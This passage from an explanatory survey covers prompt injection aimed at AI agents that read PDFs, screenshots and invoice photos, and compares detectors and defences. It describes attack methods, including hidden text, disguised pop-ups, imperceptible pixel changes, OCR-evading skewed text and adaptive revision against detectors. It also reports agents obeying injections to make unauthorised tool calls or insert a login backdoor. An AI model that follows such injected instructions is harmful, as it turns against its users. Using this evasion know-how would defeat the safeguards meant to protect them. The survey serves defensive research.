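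The perfect detection rate is little evidence that PhantomLint can catch unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases known from hidden prompts, and several of these closely matched PhantomLint's own list. The test does show that the comparison works once the program has flagged a passage. But a hidden line giving a new bank account might not resemble any of the ten phrases, in which case the program would never run OCR on it.

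The ICML test also does not show how many prompts the program missed. Murray chose these papers partly because the organisers had found hidden prompts among accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found no real ones. Authors may have removed them before publication, or the program may have missed them. Murray inspected the three flagged papers but did not report checking the rest.

A developer could drop the list of phrases and compare all the text in every document. This would catch the hidden bank account but take longer and produce more false alarms. Even with the list, PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per research paper on a 2021 laptop.

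*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows where some of the extra alarms could come from. It describes a scanner that looks for several kinds of mismatch between how a PDF's page looks and the text the file contains. Signs of hidden injections were rare in ordinary files, but font warnings were common in academic papers, because typesetting software often leaves out the table that links character shapes to letters. The researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen font warnings, and all were harmless. A firm could reasonably block a file for hidden sentences, but it would have to treat font warnings more leniently.

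A developer can avoid having to detect hidden text by converting each page to an image and sending only the images. The developer has to do this before uploading the file, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's services supply a PDF's stored text along with the page images. With only images, the model may misread a digit that it could have copied from the stored text. The developer also has to make the images small enough that the service won't shrink them, or the resizing problem returns.

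### Instructions visible to both

Comparing a document's stored text with the page can only find differences between them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden prompts in PDFs, notes that a detector that reads only stored text may miss an attack in the page's pixels, while one that uses only OCR may miss hidden content in the file. PhantomLint uses both sources but starts with the stored text, so it may have no stored text to examine if an attacker puts instructions inside a picture on the page.

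OCR software may also miss words that the model can read. DeepKeep (2026) announced that skewed or distorted text in images got past OCR scanners while commercial models still read it correctly. The company sells security products for AI systems and made the claim in a press release, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, some text would still reach the model unchecked even if every embedded picture were scanned with OCR.

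A more basic limit is that neither tool is designed to catch visible instructions. Murray's collection included six documents with prompts that a person could see, and PhantomLint flagged none of them. This was intended, because the program checks only for hidden prompts and has to let through papers that discuss the subject openly. But if a supplier adds an instruction to an invoice in small print, the stored text will match the OCR result and PhantomLint won't flag it. ScaleGuard would also let it through if it is readable at full size. The employee would have to read the small print to notice it.

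## Detectors that screen screenshots for injected instructions

The firm's assistant might also collect invoices from suppliers' web portals, taking a screenshot at each step. An attacker could put a pop-up over an invoice with a plainly visible request, which ScaleGuard and PhantomLint are not designed to catch. A detector has to judge from the screenshot whether someone is trying to redirect the agent. This is hard because ordinary web pages also contain many instructions, such as "Continue" buttons and requests to sign in.

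*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the first broad comparison of such detectors. The researchers took six published attacks on web agents and assembled 2,022 malicious images, mostly screenshots, and 948 harmless ones. They also collected 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, then tested six detectors on the images and six on the text.

### How the detectors work

The simplest way to detect an injection is to give a general model the screenshot and ask whether it contains one. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. With the same prompt, GPT-4o flagged 38% of the malicious images and LLaVA flagged none, so the detection rate depends heavily on the model.

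Two other detectors use prompts less directly. Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret string, then shows it the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text instead. This method caught none of the malicious text. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an image, asks a model to describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. It caught 7% of the malicious images and flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones.

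Embedding detectors convert each sample into a vector and train a simple classifier to separate malicious vectors from harmless ones. They take little compute to run, but the image version detected only 3% of attacks and the text version detected none. Fine-tuning retrains the model itself as a yes-or-no classifier. The fine-tuned LLaVA detected 21% of the malicious images but flagged 12% of the harmless screenshots.

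An ensemble combines several detectors and flags a sample if any of them does. The image ensemble caught 50% of attacks, more than any single detector, but also flagged 17% of harmless screenshots. Requiring a majority of the detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but reduced the detection rate to 1%.

The trained detectors were at a disadvantage because their training data came from general attacks rather than attacks on web agents. To test the effect of this, the team retrained the text embedding classifier on samples from one of the web attacks, WASP. It then caught 90% of the WASP samples it was tested on, but still none from any other attack. Retraining a detector on known attacks may therefore give little protection against new kinds.

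### Why text and image detectors miss different attacks

The table shows how much of each attack three detectors caught. PromptArmor, the best single text detector, prompts GPT-4o to judge text.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | PromptArmor (text) | Prompted GPT-4o (screenshots) | Image ensemble (screenshots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Adds posts containing instructions | 61% | 93% | 100% |
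| VPI | Adds pop-ups, emails or messages | 55% of emails and messages, 96% of web text | 94% | 95% |
| EIA | Adds a faint form element | 92% with explicit instructions, 0% without | 78% | 84% |
| Pop-up | Adds a pop-up | 1% | 75% | 85% |
| VWA-Adv | Alters a product photo so that software captions it wrongly | 40% with explicit instructions, 0% without | 0% | 12% |
| WebInject | Makes pixel changes that people can't see | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
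| *Harmless samples flagged* | | 0.1% | 0.28% | 17% |

The difference is clearest with pop-ups. Their text is a request to click, padded with ordinary-looking words, and even the ensemble of text detectors caught only about 1% of it, while GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the change in the page's appearance, since a box across the middle of a page is conspicuous even when its wording is bland. The opposite happened with EIA, where the attacker styles the extra element to match the page, so the instruction is easier to find in the text than in the screenshot.

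Both kinds of detector mostly missed attacks that contained no explicit instruction. In one VWA-Adv sample, the text only states a false price for the product, so a detector that looks for instructions is unlikely to flag it.

The detectors also failed against pixel changes that people can't see. GPT-4o flagged none of the 500 WebInject screenshots. This attack is a greater risk to agents built on open models than to those built on closed commercial ones, because the attacker needs access to the agent's model to calculate the pixel changes.

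Even the successful text detections seem to depend on blunt wording. The team rewrote the WASP posts by hand to make the same requests less explicitly, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 36%. (The paper puts the starting figure at 61% in one place and 70% in another.)

### A faster detector without a large model

GPT-4o is also slow for this job. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed it at 14.5 seconds per image in *SnapGuard*. At that speed, an agent that takes 20 screenshots to fetch an invoice would spend nearly five minutes waiting for its detector. Their own detector, also called SnapGuard and released in April 2026, takes 1.8 seconds, runs on an ordinary processor and needs no graphics memory.

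SnapGuard checks the picture and the words separately. For the picture, it calculates the gradient at each pixel, which is how sharply the brightness changes there, and then takes the variance of the gradient's size across the whole image:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{(i,j)}\big(\lVert \nabla x_{i,j} \rVert\big)$$

Here $x$ is the screenshot and $(i,j)$ is a pixel's position. An ordinary web page mixes sharp letters, photographs and blank space, so its score is high. Du and colleagues found that injected content tends to make the picture smoother, which lowers the score. They flag any image that scores below 4,450, a threshold they chose to keep this check's false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

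To check the text, SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can make faint lettering readable. It then uses fixed patterns to search for prompts to click or follow links, requests for passwords, and orders to override the task. OCR accounts for nearly 99% of the running time. A developer could also have a model filter the OCR text.

On an expanded version of Liu and colleagues' images, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. Its advantage came mainly from attacks that alter pixels. It caught 53% of WebInject screenshots and 75% of altered product photos, while GPT-4o caught 0% and 4%. GPT-4o did better on pop-ups, catching 84% to SnapGuard's 70%. SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged almost none.

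Du and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which is 0.75 for SnapGuard and 0.71 for GPT-4o. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct). About 70% of the test images were malicious, so false alarms had little effect on precision. They would lower it much more on a supplier's portal, where nearly every screenshot would be harmless.

The team also removed or replaced parts of SnapGuard to see what each contributed. Without the smoothness check, the average detection rate fell from 66% to 49%, and the average false positive rate fell from 9% to 5%. Replacing the phrase patterns with a small language model lowered the detection rate to 37% and raised the false positive rate to 18%.

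Figures from the two papers are only roughly comparable. The image embedding detector flagged 25% of harmless images in Du and colleagues' tests but 0.3% in Liu and colleagues', so the test set-up can affect results as much as the detection method does.

### What the false alarms add up to

Suppose the firm's agent takes 10,000 screenshots, and 10 of them contain a malicious pop-up. At the rates in *WAInjectBench*, GPT-4o would detect 75% of the 10, which is 7 or 8, and wrongly flag 0.28% of the other 9,990, which is 28. Only about one flag in five would be correct. In general, if a fraction $b$ of screenshots is malicious, then

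$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot b}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot b + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-b)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When $b$ is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. SnapGuard would catch 7 of the 10 pop-ups and raise about 1,400 false alarms.

The 0.28% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 2 screenshots out of 722. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms. Ten malicious screenshots in 10,000 may also be an overestimate. At the open-web rate that Khodayari and colleagues estimated, GPT-4o would raise about 350 false alarms for every injected page the agent visited.

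False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a task takes 20 screenshots and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.28% would interrupt about 5% of harmless tasks, and a rate of 14% would interrupt 95%. Screenshots of the same page look alike, so errors would tend to cluster in fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for their text ensemble, which wrongly flags 2.5% of forum comments and issue reports. With nearly seven of these on a page, it would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

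In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of them from the AI company Perplexity, collected about 1.1 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that either its built-in classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged. Three newer models then voted on whether each page contained a real injection, and the vote was yes for only 5.3% of the pages. The team had made the initial filter deliberately broad, so the figure shows how much harmless material such a filter can flag, not the precision of the classifier alone.

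### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, so their results may understate what a prompted detector can do. *BrowseSafe++* includes newer models. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, most built around injections from live websites. The pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't do well merely by recognising certain topics or layouts.

The table shows the results for screenshots. The detection rates follow from the team's reported accuracy and false positive rates, and the last column applies the false positive rates to the 10,000-screenshot example.

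| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | False alarms in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6.1% | About 610 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% | About 2,800 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% | About 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% | About 670 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% | About 1,250 |

The four general models are small or inexpensive. The team tested larger models only on text versions of the pages, where GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. Newer models therefore still raise many false alarms, at least with the prompt the team used.

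The team trained its own detector, a small model called BrowseSafe-Guard, on the pairs. During training, they penalised it for misclassifying a page and for failing to score the injected page well above its clean twin. Its results are the best in the table, but the training and test pages came from the same collection. Liu and colleagues' experience with WASP suggests it could do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

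Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, claim far better results from prompting. They give a model four worked examples and, for WebInject, tell it to check the pixels for unnatural noise before reading the words. Their best model detected 99.8% of 500 WebInject images, where GPT-4o had detected none. But the harmless images in their visual tests were mainly 1,000 photographs of yoga poses. A detector that flagged every web page and no yoga photographs would do almost as well, so the method needs to be tested on clean screenshots.

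### Attackers who revise the page

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors against attackers who adapt. The attack pop-ups resemble ordinary notices, such as a security check or a request to sign in again. The harmful part is the button's destination, which is in the page's code and doesn't appear in the screenshot. An attack succeeds if the agent requests a file, types into the attacker's sign-in page or grants a permission before the detector raises an alarm.

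The team used two kinds of agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, one that received only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 92% of runs with the first and 89% with the second. Three of the simpler detectors from *WAInjectBench* raised no alarms, though the team did not test a prompted GPT-4o. WARD, a detector trained specifically for web agents, had prevented any attack from being completed in tests with openly worded pop-ups from an earlier benchmark. It made almost no difference to the new attacks, which still succeeded in 87% to 92% of runs.

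SnapGuard did best against the fixed attacks, cutting their success rate to 24% for the screenshot-only agent and 16% for the second agent. But nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from the smoothness check, and plain borders around the second agent's screenshots had lowered the scores. When the team then let an attacking model revise each page up to ten times, using SnapGuard's measurements as feedback, the success rates rose to 78% and 81%.

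After the team retrained WARD on their attack pages, the success rate for those attacks fell to zero, but WARD flagged far more harmless pop-ups. The share it flagged rose from about 1% to 39% for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other agent. A fake sign-in notice can look exactly like a real one, and a detector that receives only the screenshot can't check where the button leads.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction, a guard that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. It let 88% of adaptive attacks through for the screenshot-only agent and 74% for the other. On harmless pages, it raised alarms in 5 of 60 runs for the screenshot-only agent and 43 of 60 for the other.

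### What should happen after a flag

An agent may follow an injected instruction even when the same model can detect it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents, using text versions of the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it had flagged that injection when asked only to classify the page. It is therefore safer to run a separate detector and have software outside the agent act on its flag than to rely on the agent to ignore anything suspicious.

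Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent stop using a website once a detector flags anything the agent has seen there. This protects the firm's money, but when most flags are false, employees would have to fetch many invoices by hand. Anyone who can post a comment on the portal could also easily stop the agent by setting off the detector on purpose.

Another option is to drop the flagged content and let the agent continue. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with the text version of BrowseSafe-Guard and an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The software replaced every flagged page with a blocking notice. The success rate of the original injections fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. When an attacker could revise the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate fell only from 94% to 84%. The detector also flagged 7% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary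 tasks dropped from 98% to 91%. In 14 cases the attacker succeeded even though the software had blocked the page, sometimes because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the task.

Blocking did slow the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, with a complete failure counted as 64 attempts. A firm that logged the flags could use the extra time to cut off the portal. The delay wouldn't help if the attacker had perfected the page beforehand on another copy of the same assistant.

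Dropping content is cruder with screenshots because a yes-or-no detector does not locate the suspicious part of the image. The software has to withhold the whole screen, including the invoice.

Asking an employee avoids discarding good pages. In the 10,000-screenshot example, using GPT-4o as the detector would produce a manageable 35 or so questions, while SnapGuard would produce about 1,400. One of Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups would look like an ordinary sign-in notice to a person too, so the question should include the address behind the button as well as the screenshot.

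The response to a flag could also depend on the agent's next action. The agent could continue reading the portal while a tool gate held any payment, download or password entry for approval, so a false alarm would not interrupt a task that only involves reading. None of these teams tested such a rule, and it would not stop attacks that the detector misses. For those, the firm would still need its standing rule that payments go only to accounts in the supplier register.

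## Reading the text out of an image before the model answers

A developer can run OCR on a photographed invoice and use software to filter or label the transcript before the model receives it. Chen and colleagues, who set out the threat model of an attacker with a single image, tested three versions of this defence in *Repeat-After-Me* and compared them with four simpler ones.

### How the test worked

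The team took 100 scanned documents from DocVQA, a public collection, each with an ordinary question about its contents. For each question, the model had a tool, such as one for making bank transfers or granting access to a smart lock, and an instruction to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it, which none of the questions did. An attack succeeded only if the model issued the exact unauthorised tool call the attacker had chosen.

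The attack adds a line of readable text to the document and uses another AI model to reword the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts. Without a defence, it succeeded on 47% of the documents against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier methods tested for comparison never exceeded 18% against these models. The attack also hijacked OpenClaw, an agent program connected to a chat channel.

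These rates apply when the attacker can practise on the same document, question and model, but a supplier would rarely know exactly what the employee would ask. When the team reused the finished lines on different documents with different questions, the success rate fell to 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini.

The results also apply only to images that the user supplies, like the employee's photograph of an invoice. An agent that fetches an invoice from a web portal may receive it as a tool output. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in that case, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than users' messages, but they did not test this.

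### The seven defences

Two of the defences only add a warning to the model's instructions. Image-As-Data tells the model that instructions inside images don't come from the user and that it should treat them as material to summarise. Tool-Suppress forbids any tool call that the user's current message doesn't explicitly require.

Another two alter the picture. One saves it as a much lower-quality JPEG, and the other blurs it by halving its resolution and enlarging it again.

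The remaining three use OCR. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, transcribes the document, and the main model receives the transcript along with the user's question and the original image. The three versions treat the transcript differently:

- **Filtered OCR:** GPT-5-mini also looks for injected instructions and leaves out any it finds.
- **Filtered OCR with a warning:** The main model gets the filtered transcript and a notice that the image may contain malicious instructions. The notice tells it not to follow any instruction that appears only in the image.
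- **Unfiltered OCR marked as untrusted:** The transcript includes everything, even the injected line. A sentence before it and another after it tell the main model that the text is untrusted and that it should not follow instructions inside.

The table shows the attack success rate with each defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
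| Warning: Image-As-Data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: Tool-Suppress | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Blurring by resizing | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Marked OCR did best overall, with an average rate of about 11% across the three models, compared with 60% for no defence. But blurring worked best for GPT-5.5, filtered OCR with a warning for Opus 4.7, and marked OCR only for Gemini. Tool-Suppress cut the rate for Opus 4.7 from 47% to 8% but made almost no difference for GPT-5.5. A firm that changed the model behind its invoice assistant would therefore have to retest its defences.

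Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 100 documents. A measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so the rates of 3% and 6% for Opus 4.7 don't establish which of the two OCR defences is better.

Chen and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to the defences. They optimised each image against the undefended model and then switched on the defence. Marked OCR resembles Spotlighting, which did well against fixed attacks but failed against the adaptive search used by Nasr and colleagues. The 5% for Gemini is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

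There may also be a smaller bias, because a search with up to 1,600 attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. Some of the successful images might fail if the attacker sent them again, and any such failures would have made the defences look better than they were.

### What the test leaves out

Chen and colleagues do not report utility for any of the seven defences, so readers cannot tell whether the defended models still answered the questions correctly.

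Measuring the answers would not have revealed every drawback either. None of the questions required a tool, so a model that stopped using tools altogether could still have answered every question, with an attack success rate of zero. If a warning made an invoice assistant less likely to make the payments it has to make, employees would notice quickly, but the problem would not have shown up in this test.

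The invoice assistant also faces a harder problem than the models in the test. When the employee asks it to pay an invoice, the injected line only has to change the account number. Tool-Suppress would not forbid the payment call, because the user's message requires a payment.

For tasks like those in the test, a tool gate would have done better than any of the seven defences. If an employee only wants to know the date on an invoice, ordinary software can switch off every tool until the model has answered, so that no wording in the image can cause a tool call.

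But such a gate would not stop the model from revealing private information in its answer. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues put personal details in the model's instructions and told it not to disclose them. The attack extracted the chosen detail 90% of the time from Opus 4.7 and 99% from the other two models. The team did not test the defences against this version of the attack.

### Compression and blurring

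JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. Losing this detail can disrupt an attack made of tiny pixel changes. Printed letters are larger, high-contrast shapes, so they often remain readable even when their edges blur.

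Blurring also affects small text more than large text. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses one thin dark stroke and one thick one, using the same brightness scale as before:

$$90\ \ 10\ \ |\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ |\ \ 10\ \ 10\ \ |\ \ 10\ \ 10$$

If the software halves the row by averaging each pair, it gets 50, 90, 10, 10. Enlarging this gives:

$$50\ \ 50\ \ |\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ |\ \ 10\ \ 10\ \ |\ \ 10\ \ 10$$

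The thin stroke has faded to grey, while the thick one is unchanged.

This may explain some of the differences between models. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the size of the injected text without any defence. With letters 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time against GPT-5.5, about the same as with blurring. It succeeded 76% of the time against Gemini, which blurring also did little to protect. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because tiny letters cut the attack's success rate to 7% but blurring only cut it to 25%.

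If blurring works by making the injected line hard to read, it is likely to do the same to the amount due. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found a similar trade-off when they converted documents to page images at several resolutions and text sizes. Increasing the page width from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised Qwen3-VL-8B's obedience to one kind of injected command by more than 25 percentage points. But at the coarsest setting, its score on ordinary questions was 42.2, compared with 48.7 at the default setting. (The score measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, with a maximum of 100.)

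Compression is better suited to attacks that people can't see. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) includes tests of JPEG compression against invisible pixel changes on several older open models. With compression, attacks succeeded about 2% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and the images. The highest rates were for TextVQA, a collection of photographs that contain text.

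Diffusion purification cleans an image more thoroughly. The software adds random noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. This repaints the picture and wipes out the attacker's pixel changes. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that this stopped every pixel-level attack they tried on four open models. But three of the models kept only 67% to 69% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The losses were greatest on documents, charts and web pages, because the repainting erased fine text. A firm that used this on invoices would risk misread amounts.

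Nguyen and colleagues reduced this drawback by intervening only when an answer looked suspicious. Their method, AVERT, checks whether the answer depends on unusual activity inside the model, or would be just as likely if the user had asked something unrelated. If so, it removes the unusual activity and has the model answer again. The four models kept at least 96% of their ordinary performance, and at most 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker optimised images to survive the removal step, the success rate rose to between 23% and 26% on the one model tested. AVERT requires access to the model's internal activity, so a firm that rents a commercial model couldn't add it.

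### Why filtering did worse than marking

Removing the injected line from the transcript gave worse results than leaving it in. Chen and colleagues left the line in the original image, which the main model still received, and the plain filtered version included no warning to ignore it.

Suppose a supplier adds small print to an invoice to redirect the payment. Filtered OCR gives the main model a clean transcript and a photograph that still contains the small print, with no instruction to prefer the transcript. Marked OCR leaves the small print in both, but labels it in the transcript as text the model should not follow. The model may then apply that label to the same words in the photograph. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

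The filter, GPT-5-mini, may also have missed some injections, since Chen and colleagues do not report how many it caught. If it missed one, the main model would receive the injected line in both the image and the supposedly clean transcript. The warning could make such a miss more dangerous, because it describes the transcript as sanitised and tells the model to distrust only instructions missing from it.

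The three OCR versions also came with different warnings, so comparing filtered with marked OCR does not isolate the effect of filtering. The two filtered versions differ only in the added notice, which cut the attack success rate from 19% to 3% for Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% for Gemini, but only from 38% to 32% for GPT-5.5.

Image-As-Data, which uses a warning but no OCR, had a lower attack success rate than plain filtered OCR on all three models, though the difference for GPT-5.5 was only two percentage points. For Gemini, it did about as well as filtered OCR with a warning. Much of the benefit of the filtered versions may therefore come from the warning, which takes far less compute than running a second model.

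A fairer test of filtering would put the same markings on filtered and unfiltered transcripts, and run each with and without the original image. Chen and colleagues call their work on defences an initial study and leave a fuller comparison to later research.

Developers who filter the transcript could also remove suspicious text from the image. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) proposes TaCo-Guard, a defence of this kind for smart glasses and other wearable devices. TaCo-Guard uses OCR to find the areas of an image that contain text, uses a language model to score each area for risk, and blurs the risky ones before the main model receives the image. On an invoice, this could hide the small print but leave the amount due visible.

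TaCo-Guard still depends on a model recognising the injected line, and the text detectors for web agents often failed when the wording was bland. Invoices also contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. A strict filter might hide these too, and *Devil in the Lens* acknowledges that overly aggressive masking can remove useful information.

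### What OCR misses

All these OCR defences assume that the OCR software can find the attacker's instructions. The security vendor DeepKeep challenges this assumption, claiming that skewed text gets past OCR scanners. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company found the weakness in GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep also says that models could read nearly invisible text, such as white letters on a white background.

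In one test, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model retrieved an image containing hidden instructions from a public code repository. As well as the page, it added a login system with administrator access, which an attacker could have used to control the site. Davison reports that the success rate varied between models but gives no figures.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some independent support to the claim about faint text. When they lowered the contrast of the injected line until the text nearly matched the page, the attack failed completely against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but still succeeded 77% of the time against Gemini. They did not check whether OCR software could read the faint line, so the experiment doesn't show that the line would have escaped a filter.

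The type of OCR probably matters as well. GPT-5-mini is a VLM, and it may cope better with skewed text than traditional OCR software, but it might also follow an injected instruction instead of transcribing it. Traditional OCR software only recognises characters and can't follow instructions.

Images can carry instructions without containing any text for OCR to find. In *Securing Agentic AI*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, shows models interpreting rows of pictures as commands. A model treated a row showing a printer, a waving person and a globe as a puzzle and wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". Other picture sequences led models to read and delete files. An OCR transcript of such an image would be empty, so a text filter would pass it.

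NVIDIA presents these attacks as demonstrations and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often pictures would override a user's explicit request. Picture-based attacks also seem badly suited to invoice fraud. A payment needs an exact account number, which is hard to express in pictures, and if the attacker printed the digits, OCR could read them. Attackers would be more likely to use pictures for a short command, such as deleting a file.

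NVIDIA concludes that developers should focus on the model's outputs and check them before they trigger code or file access. Like Trail of Bits, it also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before sensitive actions.

### Withholding the text or the image

Another option is to give the main model the picture with the words removed, as Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) did in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with a printed note in view. They counted an attack as successful if the model's plan matched what the note was meant to achieve. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

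The team then used OCR to find the text in each photograph and covered it with a plain colour. None of the attacks succeeded in 5,400 trials. Those trials were ten repeats of each of 540 combinations of model, note, command and table layout, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The team also didn't optimise the notes to escape OCR. But masking did better than telling the models to ignore text in the scene, which still left GPT-4o with an attack success rate of 6.7%.

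Masking didn't interfere with the sorting, because a model can tell a banana from a carrot without reading text. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that masking could impair tasks that depend on labels, such as identifying medicines. It would be useless for an invoice assistant, because it would remove the account number and the amount along with the small print.

The firm could instead give the main model only the transcript, so a filter could check everything the model receives. Skewed text that the OCR software missed would not reach the model, and neither would commands made of pictures. Invisible pixel changes could affect the model only by causing errors in the transcript.

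The main model would also lose whatever the transcript leaves out, including signatures, stamps, logos and charts. The software may read the columns of an invoice in the wrong order and put a price beside the wrong item, or it may misread a digit in the account number. The model could not check the picture to find or correct these errors. A browser agent would also struggle, because it needs to know where each button is on the screen.

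Liu, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed injected commands far more often in OCR text than in page images. Withholding the image could therefore increase the risk from any injected line that remains in the transcript, so a text-only system needs a strict rule about what the transcript may contain.

For invoices, ordinary code could keep only the payee, account number and amount, each in a fixed format. A field that accepts only digits can't contain an instruction, but the payee's name is free text and could. The code could replace the name with the matching entry in the supplier register, or hold the invoice if there is no match. The firm would also miss legitimate notes, such as an explanation of a disputed charge, unless an employee read the invoice too.

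## Why the same words are obeyed more as text than as pixels

Most models are much more likely to obey an instruction in typed characters than the same instruction in a picture. It therefore matters whether the supplier's small print reaches the model as a photograph or as an OCR transcript, even though the words are the same. A developer can use this difference as a defence, but can lose that defence without noticing by pasting OCR text into a prompt.

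### When typed and pictured instructions conflict

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests the gap most directly. The team wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as writing in French and writing in German. Each model received one instruction as typed text and the other as words in an image. The team varied which instruction appeared in the image and which came first, and ran every combination five times, for 420 queries per model.

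When given both a typed and a pictured instruction, all six models favoured the typed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the pictured one, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The exact figure for Kimi is unreliable because, with 420 queries, a ratio of 300 means that it followed the picture about once. When the only instruction was in a picture, all six models followed it almost every time, so they could read pictured instructions and act on them.

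Zhang and colleagues think the preference for text comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers teach a model to carry out requests. Nearly all the requests in the training examples are typed. Images mostly appear as something to describe or answer questions about, so the model learns to treat them as content rather than as instructions.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that the gap between compliance with text and with images varies a lot between models. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, first as text and then as images with a typed note telling the model to follow the instructions in the image. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the requests as text but at most 8% as images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% as text and 22% as images, while Qwen3-VL-4B complied with almost the same share of each, 49% and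 48%. These were jailbreaks, though, and the typed note gave the image the user's authority, which a supplier's small print doesn't have.

### Turning outside text into pictures

Zhang and colleagues built a defence called Pictionary that uses this gap. Software takes any text that an outsider could have written, renders it as an image of black letters on a white background, and gives the model the image instead of the text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. Since the software usually can't identify which tool outputs an attacker has influenced, it renders all of them as images.

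If a supplier sent an invoice in the body of an email, the assistant would receive a picture of the email. The picture would still include the small print, because Pictionary removes nothing, but the model should be less inclined to act on it. An attacker can imitate the tags that developers put around untrusted text, but can't type anything that would move their words out of a picture.

Zhang and colleagues place attacks made as images outside Pictionary's scope and state that it provides no protection against them. It therefore does not help with photographed invoices, scans or screenshots. For a system that reads media, the defence is useful mainly for the text that arrives alongside them, such as emails, web pages and database records.

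The team tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject, which they built themselves, pairs four documents with 14 unwanted tool calls, for 56 combinations. An attack succeeded there if the model called the attacker's chosen tool, even with the wrong details. On AgentDojo, they used 130 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and an attack had to achieve the exact goal to succeed. They tried seven fixed attacks on each combination and counted it as compromised if any worked.

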